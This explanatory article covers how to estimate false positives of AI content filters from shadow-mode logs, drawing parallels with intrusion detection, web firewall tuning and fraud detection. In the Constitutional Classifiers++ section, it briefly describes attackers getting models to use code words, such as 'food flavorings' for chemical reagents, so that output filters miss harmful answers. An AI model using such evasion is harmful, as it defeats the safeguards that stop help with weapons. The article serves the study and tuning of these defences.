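# Estimating false positives of AI content filters from logged but unenforced decisions

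## What a false positive is and why blocking hides it

A content filter for an AI system is a classifier, usually a smaller AI model, that screens what users send to a model, what the model returns, or both, and can trigger a block. Companies use these filters to keep their models from helping with things such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Every filter lets some forbidden material through and stops some harmless requests. The second kind of mistake is a false positive, and an operator will want to know how often it will happen before letting the filter block anything.

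One way to estimate false positives is to run the filter in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic and logs what it would have blocked but lets everything through. The log records only the filter's decisions, so someone still has to determine whether they were right.

### Where a filter sits and what a block does

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes two filters that guard Anthropic's Claude models. The input filter reads the user's prompt. The output filter reads the answer as the model writes it, and at every token (a word or a piece of one) it estimates how likely the full answer is to turn out harmful. Once this score passes a threshold set by the operator, the system cuts the answer off.

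A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange filter, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Attackers had learned to make the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, and an answer like that looks harmless without the prompt. In the final system, a classifier that needs very little compute scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a second classifier that needs more. The two scores combined determine whether to refuse. A flag is the final decision that a piece of traffic should be blocked, whether or not it is then blocked, so passing an exchange to the second stage is not a flag. Ten million exchanges would produce about 550,000 escalations and, at the refusal rate the paper reports, about 5,000 refusals, so counting escalations as flags would overstate the number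 of flags by a factor of about a hundred.

A lower threshold catches more harmful traffic but also flags more harmless traffic. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) while false positives stayed under fixed ceilings. Under one ceiling, the false positive rate could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than an unguarded system's on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. An earlier prototype, which they had tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

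A block can take several forms for the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the most common one, a fallback, in which the system re-runs the flagged request on a less capable model, shows a notice, and leaves the conversation on that model until the user switches back. If a request tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, the system refuses it and does not fall back to another model. If the block comes midway through an answer, the user still pays for the part already written. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users of Claude Fable 5, a more capable model with broader filters, can turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation. For developers who call the models from their own software, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a block arrives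 as a normal response with "refusal" as its stop reason, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it.

The filters also check everything the model receives, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

### Four counts and five rates

Suppose a filter runs over 10,000,000 exchanges, each a request and its response. Of these, 1,000 are harmful, meaning they fall under the operator's written policy, and the rest are benign. The filter flags 750 of the harmful exchanges and 4,250 of the benign ones.

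| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 750 | 4,250 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 9,994,750 | 9,995,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

These counts are invented, but the share of flagged traffic matches the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues found in a one-month shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Five rates can be calculated from the table.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
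|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | flagged ÷ all | 5,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.05% |
| False positive rate | flagged benign ÷ all benign | 4,250 ÷ 9,999,000 ≈ 0.0425% |
| Precision | flagged harmful ÷ all flagged | 750 ÷ 5,000 = 15% |
| Recall | flagged harmful ÷ all harmful | 750 ÷ 1,000 = 75% |
| Prevalence | harmful ÷ all | 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.01% |

Only the flag rate comes straight out of the log. The other four need someone to judge which exchanges were harmful.

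The false positive rate is the share of benign exchanges that the filter flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The two can give very different impressions of the same filter. This one flags only about one benign exchange in 2,350, but 17 out of every 20 flags are wrong. A typical user with an ordinary question will almost never be blocked, but a user who is blocked has most likely done nothing the policy forbids.

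People also confuse the flag rate with the false positive rate. The 0.05% in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues is the proportion of all queries that the system would refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work, presents it as a refusal rate on harmless queries, and United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* reports it as a false positive rate. When harmful traffic is rare, the flag rate is effectively an upper limit on the false positive rate. Even if all 5,000 flags in the example were wrong, the false positive rate would still round to 0.05%. But if nine flags in ten were correct, it would be about 0.005%, a tenth of the flag rate. Precision can't be calculated from the flag rate alone.

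### The base-rate argument

A filter with a false positive rate under 0.05% but a precision of 15% seems paradoxical. The same apparent paradox arises in intrusion detection, the automated search for attacks in a computer system's records. Stefan Axelsson explained it in a conference paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), and at greater length in a journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

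He began with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the people who are sick. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. The base rate is the share of people who have the disease, which filter operators would call prevalence.

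He then imagined a small computer site that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms are real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the share drops to 58%. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson thought people would ignore the alarms at that point.

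The general formula is Bayes' theorem, written here in the terms of the table:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

For the content filter this gives (0.0001 × 0.75) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.75 + 0.9999 × 0.000425), or 15%. Because the benign term has a weight of 0.9999 and the harmful term only 0.0001, precision depends far more on the false positive rate than on recall. Raising recall from 75% to 100% would lift precision only to 19%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would lift it to about 64%.

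Precision also changes with the share of harmful traffic, even if the filter stays the same. If only 100 of the ten million exchanges were harmful, the filter would catch 75 of them and still flag about 4,250 benign ones, so precision would be below 2%. With 10,000 harmful exchanges, it would be around 64%. An operator therefore can't apply a precision figure from a test set, where harmful examples are plentiful, to live traffic, where they are rare. The false positive rate carries over better, provided the benign traffic is similar.

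Axelsson acknowledged that his underlying probabilities were subjective and that his result depended on the unit of analysis, which he had set somewhat arbitrarily at ten audit records. The same caution applies to content filters, where one conversation can contain dozens of exchanges and several flags. The core of his argument has lasted, however. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that the fallacy still affected the field two decades later and that the field still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate.

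Part of the trouble is that "false alarm rate" has two meanings. Security researchers use it to mean the false positive rate, and *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines it that way. But in ordinary speech it suggests the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus precision. Axelsson himself slipped into this second sense when he wrote of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms.

His argument applies only partly to content filters. He worried that a security officer with other duties would learn to ignore a detector that raised too many false alarms. An enforced filter doesn't rely on an officer's attention. At a precision of 15% it goes on blocking just as reliably, including the benign requests of 4,250 users. Whether stopping 750 harmful exchanges justifies that depends on how harmful they are. Many operators would accept that many false positives to block help with a biological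 weapon, but probably not to block rude language.

### The missing outcome

All of this assumes that someone can tell which flags were wrong. Enforcement makes that harder because the system either allows or blocks each exchange, and no one sees what would have happened under the other choice.

| | Under enforcement, the operator sees | In shadow mode, the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged exchanges | what follows a block | what follows when they pass |
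| Exchanges not flagged | what follows when they pass | what follows when they pass |

Suppose a student asks how nerve agents act on the body, and an input filter blocks the question. The model never responds, so a reviewer has only the prompt to judge. The model might have given a textbook explanation, declined on its own, or gone into detail that the policy forbids. In the running example, the operator of an enforced input filter would have complete records of 9,995,000 exchanges but no responses for the 5,000 blocked ones, which are the only ones that can contain a false positive.

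An output filter leaves a little more to review, because the model has written the start of the answer, but the rest is missing. Sharma and colleagues noted that because the system can't reverse a decision to stop, it in effect treats the unseen remainder as harmful. Anthropic asks users to report wrong blocks, but this helps only partly, because only some users send reports and a report can't supply the answer the model never wrote.

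Shadow mode removes this difficulty. *Shadow mode deployments*, by the blogger nlathia, describes its use on a set of text classifiers meant to trigger automatic replies to customers. The team ran the classifiers on live conversations and logged each decision, but sent no replies. Staff then judged a sample of the decisions by hand, and within days the team had precision and recall on current data. When a content filter runs in shadow mode, the response exists for every flagged exchange, so a reviewer can read the whole exchange.

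However, logging without blocking also lets through all 750 harmful exchanges that the filter would have caught, unless an older safeguard stops them. Fraud teams that already block payments use a less harmful method, the random exception, in which they let through a few randomly chosen payments that they would otherwise block and see what happens.

Because shadow mode doesn't block anything, it also can't show whether a blocked user in any given exchange would have rephrased and tried again, given up, or been perfectly happy with the weaker model. The blogger similarly distinguished shadow mode, which shows whether a system makes good decisions, from a live experiment, which shows whether it changes how customers behave.

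### Wrong by policy and wrong by harm

So far, "benign" has meant "not forbidden by the policy", but a policy can forbid harmless things on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity filters to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, because a filter set to stop only clearly dangerous requests will miss some of them. Anthropic calls this buffer a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

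The biology filter went further and at first blocked almost every query. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the filter should catch and retrained the filter on them. The 85% drop therefore combines the effect of changing the rules with any change in how well the filter applies them.

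The same announcement uses the term inconsistently. It defines a false positive as a filter firing on content that is out of scope, but later applies the term to very low-risk requests inside the safety margin, which the company blocks deliberately. Requests that the company considers dual-use, meaning they could help or harm, are in scope, so blocking them counts as correct. But scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and blocking their requests would be correct under the policy but a false positive if judged by actual harm.

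The standard used to judge flags can affect the estimate more than anything else. Suppose that 3,000 of the 4,250 benign flags in the example lie inside a margin that the operator meant to block. If reviewers count the margin as part of the policy, false positives drop to 1,250, the false positive rate drops to about 0.0125%, and precision rises from 15% to 75%, even though the filter and the log are the same. Recall becomes unknown, because nobody has counted the margin requests that the filter let through.

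It would be more satisfying to define false positives by actual harm, but harm usually can't be observed. Even in shadow mode, the log ends with the conversation, and reviewers rarely learn what someone did with an answer afterwards. Estimates from a shadow log therefore have to rely on policy labels, which are reviewers' judgements of an exchange against a written policy. If that policy is broad enough, a filter can have very few false positives even though most of the people it blocks meant no harm.

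## Alarm-only operation in intrusion detection

Network security teams had to choose between logging and blocking long before anyone built content filters for AI models. An intrusion detection system inspects traffic and raises an alert when something looks like an attack, while an intrusion prevention system sits in the path of the traffic and can drop it. *Comment on Draft NIST Publications* (TaoSecurity, 2006) points out that both apply the same inspection logic. However, a false alert wastes an analyst's time, while a false drop cuts off someone doing legitimate work.

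Many prevention systems can run in alarm-only mode, where they raise alerts but let the traffic through. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes a "learning or simulation mode" that suppresses every preventive action and indicates when the system would have taken one. The guide advises administrators to start with only a few sensors and with prevention off. A new installation produces many false positives, and different sensors tend to produce the same ones, so they are easier to fix before the full rollout. NIST retired a 2012 draft revision of the guide and has not replaced the 2007 version.

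### Tuning a web application firewall

A web application firewall checks each request to a website against a list of rules before it reaches the site. Most of the rules describe a kind of attack. ModSecurity is an open-source firewall engine that operators usually combine with the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of generic rules for detecting attacks. AWS WAF is Amazon's web application firewall for sites that run on its cloud.

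In CRS, a matching rule adds points to the request's total, from 2 for a minor irregularity to 5 for a critical match, as CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains. Once all the request rules have run, the firewall blocks the request if the total has reached a threshold, which is 5 by default, so one critical match is enough. Responses have their own total and a threshold of 4. In AWS WAF, by contrast, each rule has its own action. According to AWS, Block and Allow end the evaluation immediately, while Count records the match and passes the request on to the next rule.

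The operator turns blocking off by selecting DetectionOnly in ModSecurity or by setting the new rules to Count in AWS WAF. DetectionOnly also changes how ModSecurity handles large requests. With blocking on, ModSecurity's recommended configuration rejects request bodies larger than about 13 MB, but in DetectionOnly the engine processes part of the body and lets the request through. A large upload that worked during the trial could therefore fail once blocking is turned on.

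Grouping matches by rule and field can help identify likely false positives. A ModSecurity log entry contains the rule number, the field that matched, the matching text and the page address. CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* gives the example of a WordPress blog, where an ordinary HTML heading in the field "wp_post" sets off rule 941320, which looks for malicious scripts. A single entry like this is ambiguous, but hundreds with the same rule, field and page suggest that the matches come from the site's normal operation. Grouping by rule alone is too coarse because, as ModSecurity teacher Christian Folini warns in O'Reilly's *How to tune your WAF installation to reduce false positives*, 541 alerts from one rule could come from dozens of different forms and fields. According to AWS, its WAF logs list the counting rules that matched a request separately from the rule that ended its evaluation.

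Separating attacks from legitimate matches takes knowledge of the website. Folini suggests picking out traffic from known users or local networks, or assuming that anyone who has logged in is harmless, which he admits might be naive for a large business. If attacks remain in the sample, the operator may write exceptions that let them through.

Exceptions to a rule are best kept narrow. The broadest kind turns the rule off everywhere, which is reasonable for a PHP rule on a site that doesn't use PHP. Narrower ones turn the rule off on one page or stop it from checking one field, and the narrowest exempts one field on one page. In one CRS example, rule 941150 ignores the field "text_input" on the page "/dynamic/new_post" and still checks everything else.

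In AWS WAF, the simplest exception is an Allow rule placed ahead of the troublesome one. But Allow ends the evaluation, so exempt requests also skip every later rule. *Recommended WAF Rule Order*, from AWS, urges caution with Allow for that reason. Labels, which are tags that a rule attaches to a request, give the operator more control. AWS recommends leaving the troublesome rule in Count and adding a later rule that blocks requests with the first rule's label unless they meet the conditions of the exception. The first rule then stays in Count permanently, so a Count entry in the log doesn't prove that the request got through.

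Every exception removes false positives but may also lower recall, and the operator can't measure that loss from the log because exempt traffic no longer produces entries. NIST tells administrators to check regularly that every entry in their lists of exempt hosts and users is still necessary. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines what happens when exclusions pile up in rule collections and aren't removed.

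Folini phases in blocking without ever using DetectionOnly. He runs CRS in blocking mode from the first day but sets the threshold to 10,000, so high that no legitimate request should reach it. He then lowers it to 100, 50, 20, 10 and finally 5. Before each step, he looks only at the requests that the next threshold would block and fixes the false positives among them. The scores in his example log of 897,096 requests show how many requests each threshold would have blocked before any tuning.

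| Threshold | Requests at or above it | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 4 | 0.0004% |
| 20 | 135 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 6,090 | 0.68% |
| 5 | 6,717 | 0.75% |

Most of the increase comes between 20 and 10, because 5,856 requests scored exactly 10. In practice, the later steps are easier than the table suggests. The rules behind the highest scores also cause many of the mid-range scores, so fixing the first few requests shrinks the later batches.

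An AI content filter that produces a score allows the same calculation. If the operator logs the score as well as the decision, one shadow run gives the flag rate at every threshold.

### Why alert counts mislead

Suppose a website runs three AWS WAF rules in order. Rule A looks for database commands, rule B for scripts, and rule C for too many special characters. In one day, 100 requests match at least one rule. Forty come from a legitimate page where staff post code samples, and these match all three rules. The other 60 are attacks, of which 10 match A and C, 20 match only B, and 30 match only C.

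| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with all three in Count | 50 | 60 | 80 | 190 |
| Blocks with all three in Block | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

In blocking mode, rule A blocks 50 requests before they reach B or C. Rule C's matches drop from 80 to 30, even though neither the rule nor the traffic has changed. An operator who expected all 190 matches to become blocks would overestimate the number of blocks by 90%.

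The share of mistakes changes too. The staff page accounts for 120 of the 190 matches (63%) but only 40 of the 100 blocked requests (40%). An estimate of wrongly blocked traffic therefore has to count each request once, however many rules it sets off.

Count mode is still better for finding the exceptions the rules need. In blocking mode, the log lists all 40 wrong blocks under rule A. If the operator exempts the staff page from A, B blocks those 40 requests instead, its total rises from 20 to 60, and the staff still can't post. If the operator exempts the page from B too, C blocks them. The optional early blocking setting in CRS has the same problem. It lets the firewall block a request after reading only its headers, so false positives in the body appear only after the operator has fixed the ones in the headers.

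AWS WAF also has two ways to count a rule group's matches without blocking, and they give different numbers. AWS's *How are the metrics and logs formatted for the count rule action* explains that an operator can set each rule in the group to Count, so that every request is checked against all of them. In its example, this gives counts of 50, 60 and 80. The operator can instead leave the rules on Block and override the group's result to Count. Evaluation within the group then stops at the first match, which gives 50, 20 and 30, the same counts as if the group were blocking.

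If rules A and B already block requests and the operator tests only rule C, the number of requests C records depends on its position. C records 30 requests if it runs after A and B, and all 80 requests it matches if it runs before them. The 30 are the additional requests C would block, so the operator needs that count to determine how adding C would affect users.

Rule order matters less in CRS, because by default all the request rules run before the firewall blocks or allows the request. One request can still produce many alerts. In Folini's log, the four requests that scored 60 set off 12 alerts each, and he treated all 48 as false positives. Blocking a request also removes later evidence, because the website never responds and the response rules have nothing to check. Similarly, an AI output filter has nothing to check when the input filter has blocked the prompt.

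A rate-based rule blocks a client that sends too many requests in a short time. AWS notes that requests already allowed or blocked by an earlier rule don't count toward the limit. Switching an earlier rule to blocking can therefore keep a later rate-based rule from ever firing, even though it fired regularly in count mode.

The three-rule example also assumes that the same requests arrive in both modes. But in alarm-only mode, an attacker who isn't blocked will often keep trying, and each further attempt adds to the count.

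### What field studies have measured

A security operations centre is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. These teams rarely publish their data, so most research on false alarms relies on interviews. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues instead obtained about 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering 2018 to 2022. The supercomputing centre has more than 17,000 active users and a security team of nine.

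For the last 20 months of the data, the researchers sorted 14.4 million alerts by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attacks that failed | 3.95 million | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7.06 million | 48.9% |
| Cause not determined | 3.42 million | 23.7% |

A benign trigger is an alert where the rule correctly matched what it describes, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For instance, scans by outside companies that the centre had hired to test its defences caused 2.7 million alerts. Two of the centre's analysts helped the researchers review each category of alert, and they counted a benign trigger only when the evidence was clear, so the 49% figure for benign triggers is a minimum.

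How many of these alerts were false depends on what counts as a correct alert. If only successful attacks count, precision is about 0.01%. If failed attempts count too, precision is at least 27%, and it could be as high as 51% if every unknown alert was an attack. The benign triggers resemble the harmless requests inside an AI company's safety margin.

The 1,114 alerts about successful attacks come from just three incidents, one of which produced 1,101. In November 2021, an attacker got into a server at 03:42 through a database account that had no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning outside machines. The server then made 1,069 login attempts, each raising its own alert, before an analyst cut it off at 07:11. If the system had blocked the server at the first alert, most of the later ones would not have occurred. The attacker was also scanning the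 centre's internal machines from an outside address. The centre's automatic blocking stopped that address, which produced only one alert. The two activities were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests how much an unblocked attacker can inflate the number of alerts.

Counts can also be too low. To reduce volume, the monitoring software had merged many scans from the same source into single alerts. Using connection logs to split these into one alert per target raised the total from 14.4 million to 49.5 million.

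The data also cover a change from alarms to partial blocking. Until August 2020 the centre had no automatic blocking, and its network monitor raised an average of 134,738 alerts a day. From December 2020, after the centre had begun automatically blocking the sources of certain alerts, the average was 24,965. Blocking may not explain the whole drop, because a new botnet had caused a wave of scanning in early 2018 and the centre had improved its rules by the second period, and the study can't separate these effects.

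The automatic blocking also produced false positives. The centre had designed it to act only on high-confidence patterns, but about 2.5 million of the 6.5 million alerts it handled (39%) were benign triggers. One source can raise thousands of alerts, so the share of wrongly blocked sources could be quite different.

Interviews with analysts at other organisations are consistent with this. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The practitioners reported a great many false positives, most of which turned out to be benign triggers. The study is qualitative, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate.

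*ADR* (2026) describes the closest case to an AI content filter, a detection system for AI agents that companies use internally. The system queues suspicious sessions for analysts to label. They judged 34% to be real problems, most often exposed passwords or other credentials, and 49% to be false positives. The remaining 17% were real matches without malicious intent, mostly from the company's own security testers. Precision is 34% or 51%, depending on whether the matches without malicious intent count as correct.

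Many of the false positives were long, complicated sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase, that the system had escalated as a precaution. An AI content filter could also wrongly flag long conversations. The system's benchmark wasn't designed to match how often each kind of incident happens in practice, so its scores wouldn't have predicted these shares.

These percentages all estimate precision rather than the false positive rate, because they leave out harmless traffic that raised no alert. Folini's log includes the requests that scored zero, so it could be used to calculate a false positive rate once the other requests were labelled.

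### Whether to leave alarm-only mode

Alerts protect a network only if someone acts on them in time. After automatic handling, the team of nine in Illinois still had about 13,764 alerts a day left. Attacks started more often outside working hours, but the team discovered most of them during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 a.m. In the November 2021 attack, the server attacked other organisations for almost three and a half hours while the alerts accumulated. Yang and colleagues also mention the data breach at the retailer Target, where the security team received alerts before the attack but didn't heed them. Alarm-only operation thus brings back the base-rate problem, because someone has to find the few real attacks among the false alarms.

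Some operators never leave alarm-only mode. TaoSecurity wrote in 2006 that many customers had bought prevention systems believing that false positives were a solved problem, and ended up running them in "detect only mode". This is one practitioner's impression from twenty years ago, and good figures on how common the practice is today are hard to find. Operators still face pressure to stop blocking, and CRS's documentation describes how wrong blocks lead to calls to disable the firewall or remove it.

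An operator can also stay in alarm-only mode without meaning to. A firewall with a threshold of 10,000 is officially in blocking mode but blocks almost nothing. Christian Folini's tutorial for the training site netnea, *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, explains that operators have to reduce false alarms before they can lower the threshold, and have to lower it before the firewall can stop attackers. Folini thinks substantial protection begins only at 20 or below. The Core Rule Set project tells operators to raise the threshold only temporarily, while they tune, and criticises Cloudflare and other vendors for setting their defaults well above 5.

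Operators also have good reason to leave some rules in alarm-only mode. AWS recommends blocking only when the operator is highly confident that a request is malicious. When the operator is less sure, the firewall can count the request and pass it on with a warning, so that the website can, for example, ask for a second proof of identity. The firewall can also show a CAPTCHA and block only those who fail it. The online marketplace OLX lets more of the suspicious addresses through in normal times and blocks them all when the risk is high, accepting more false positives to miss fewer attacks.

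The Illinois results support this caution. The system there was restricted to high-confidence patterns, yet 39% of the alerts it handled automatically were benign triggers, set off by approved activity. The harm depends on who is affected. A hired security tester can ask the centre to lift a block, but a customer who is blocked from paying will probably go elsewhere.

Rankin, in *Modsecurity, DetectionOnly and enforcing select rules*, shows how to enforce individual firewall rules while the rest stay in DetectionOnly. A team could first enforce the rules that produced no false positives in the log and leave the others as alarms until it has tuned them.

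Late alarms are less useful for an AI content filter than for a network. An analyst who reads a network alert three hours late can still disconnect the server. An AI company can still suspend an account after the same delay, but the user already has the answer. Permanent alarm-only operation therefore makes most sense for policies where a single forbidden answer does little harm and people need answers to the requests that the filter would wrongly block.

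## Shadow scoring and random exceptions in fraud detection

Companies that screen card payments for fraud don't need an analyst to judge every case. Cardholders who find a payment they didn't make usually dispute it, and the bank takes the money back from the shop. The company learns from this reversal, called a chargeback, that it should have blocked the payment, though only weeks or months later. But when the company blocks a payment, the cardholder has nothing to dispute, so the company never finds out whether it was right.

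According to *How we built it*, by the payment company Stripe, about one online payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and Stripe's fraud detection product, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. At those rates, about half of all blocked payments would be legitimate even if Radar caught every fraud. Stripe doesn't explain how it measured the 0.1%, and its *Payment fraud detection* describes the false positive rate as difficult to measure precisely.

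### A shadow model behind a live one

A company can test a new fraud model in shadow mode while the old one stays live. Both models score every payment, but only the live model's decision takes effect. The company therefore avoids losing money to fraud that it would stop blocking if it turned the old model off.

Suppose 1,000,000 payments arrive in a month and the live model blocks 10,000 of them. The new model would block 12,000. A few months later, the company knows the outcomes of the payments that went through.

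| | New model would block | New model would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Live model blocks | 8,000 (outcome unknown) | 2,000 (outcome unknown) |
| Live model allows | 4,000 (2,800 good, 1,200 fraudulent) | 986,000 (985,200 good, 800 fraudulent) |

On the 4,000 flags with known outcomes, the new model's precision is only 30%. This probably understates its overall precision, because it excludes the 8,000 payments that both models would block, which the live model has already removed and which probably include most of the obvious fraud. If all 8,000 were fraudulent, the new model's precision would be 77%. If all were good, it would be 10%. The number of false positives could therefore be between 2,800 and 10,800, and a longer shadow run wouldn't narrow the range.

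The log already contains all 12,000 flags but lacks the outcomes of two thirds of them. In the firewall example, by contrast, rules A and B hid matches from rule C, and the operator could recover those matches by reordering the rules.

Published tests of fraud models often have the same gap. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests a language-model-based fraud detector on 16,140 payments that an earlier system had allowed. Recall on this set is therefore the share of the earlier system's missed fraud that the detector catches. The set contains all 813 confirmed frauds but only a sample of the legitimate payments, so precision on this set doesn't carry over to live traffic either.

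In *How to measure false positives in fraud systems that hide them*, a blog post for the fraud-prevention company Sardine, Zamir notes that running a new rule over past traffic (a backtest) can overcount false positives, much as the firewall's match counts did. In production, an earlier rule may block the payment first, or a human reviewer may overrule the new rule.

### Selective labels and reject inference

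*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and used bail as its example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only released defendants can be observed returning to court or failing to. Because judges choose whom to release, the defendants with known outcomes aren't a random sample. Judges may also react to things that the records leave out, so a released defendant and a jailed one with identical records may not be equally risky.

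Their solution, which they call contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and out of every 100 defendants a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict judge 80. A researcher can have a model pick the ten riskiest of the 90 and treat them as jailed. That leaves 80 people whose outcomes are all on record, and the researcher can compare how many of them failed to return to court with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. Contraction can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge's. It also needs several decision-makers who differ in leniency, and a single fraud model with a fixed threshold is only one.

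Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If only some patients get the definitive test, estimates of the initial test's accuracy can be wrong.

Lenders have dealt with selective labels for decades, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. They fill in these missing outcomes with methods called reject inference. The crudest method labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Some methods train a model on the accepted applicants and use it to label the rejected ones. Others model the lender's decision and the applicant's repayment together.

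Few lenders can check whether these methods work. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues were able to in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024; peer-reviewed version in the *European Journal of Operational Research*, 2025) because the online lender Monedo had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including many it would normally have refused. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the two groups are otherwise comparable, these figures imply that 16% to 27% of the people it turned away would have repaid.

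The random loans also showed that a lender can badly misjudge its own model. Kozodoi and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. Estimates from accepted applicants alone missed the true value by 0.12 on average, a large error on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Giving more weight to accepted applicants who resembled the rejected ones didn't help, because weighting can't supply data on groups that the lender always rejected.

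A different method cut the error to 0.01. It assigned each rejected applicant a random outcome using a probability from an earlier risk score, calculated the model's performance, and averaged the results over many draws. The method is useful for comparing models, but using it to count wrong rejections is partly circular, since the lender may have rejected these applicants because of the same scores.

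Labelling all rejected applicants as defaulters lowered the trained model's performance to 0.67, from 0.80 when they were ignored. The best method for training reached 0.82, and Kozodoi and colleagues concluded that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a model.

The circularity also affects newer fraud systems. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud model for eBay on about 2.06 million payments that the old system had allowed and 3.91 million that it had blocked. For the blocked payments, they rewarded the model for agreeing with the risk score of eBay's newest existing model. At 80% recall, the new model's precision by dollar value was 55%, compared with 47% for the production model. But measuring precision requires chargeback labels, which blocked payments never receive,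 so the test can't show whether the new model judged those payments correctly. Qu and colleagues warn that the rewards shouldn't be treated as true labels because the rewards could pass on the old system's bias.

### Letting some flagged payments through

Instead of guessing the missing outcomes, a team can observe some of them. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a conference talk by Michael Manapat published in 2018, describes how Stripe does this. Manapat began with a fraud model that a team puts into production and retrains in exactly the same way a year later. The new version performs much worse. He attributed most of the drop to the first model rather than to fraudsters adapting. The first model had been blocking fraud all year, so the second had much less fraud to learn from.

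Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments the model would otherwise block. Each of these exceptions represents 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 flagged payments.

In the running example, the live model flags 10,000 payments, and the company now lets 500 of them through, so each represents 20 flagged payments. If 150 turn out to be good, the estimate is 150 × 20 = 3,000 false positives, and the live model's precision is about 70%. The model didn't flag another 988,000 good payments, so its false positive rate is 3,000 ÷ 991,000, or about 0.3%.

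A different random draw would have given a somewhat different estimate. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(150 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05²), or about 240, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 2,530 to 3,470. Letting 20% through would reduce the standard error to about 110, but it would also release about 1,400 frauds instead of 350. This trade-off would be much harder to accept if each exception could release instructions for a weapon.

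The same 500 exceptions also remove most of the uncertainty about the shadow model. If it would also have blocked 400 of them, and 80 of those proved good, that adds 80 × 20 = 1,600 false positives to the 2,800 already in the log.

| | Live model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Payments flagged | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Estimated false positives | 3,000 | 4,400 |
| Estimated precision | 70% | 63% |
| Estimated recall | 78% | 84% |

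The new model would catch about 600 more frauds and wrongly block about 1,400 more good payments. The company can now decide whether that is worthwhile, which it could not do from the apparent precision of 30%. As Manapat noted, the company can test any number of models and thresholds on the same data, while an ordinary live experiment compares two.

The calculation requires the probability of each exception. For every payment, Stripe logged the score, the chance of letting it through, the original decision and the actual one. If staff chose the exceptions by hand, they would probably pick payments that looked harmless, and multiplying by 20 would exaggerate the number of false positives.

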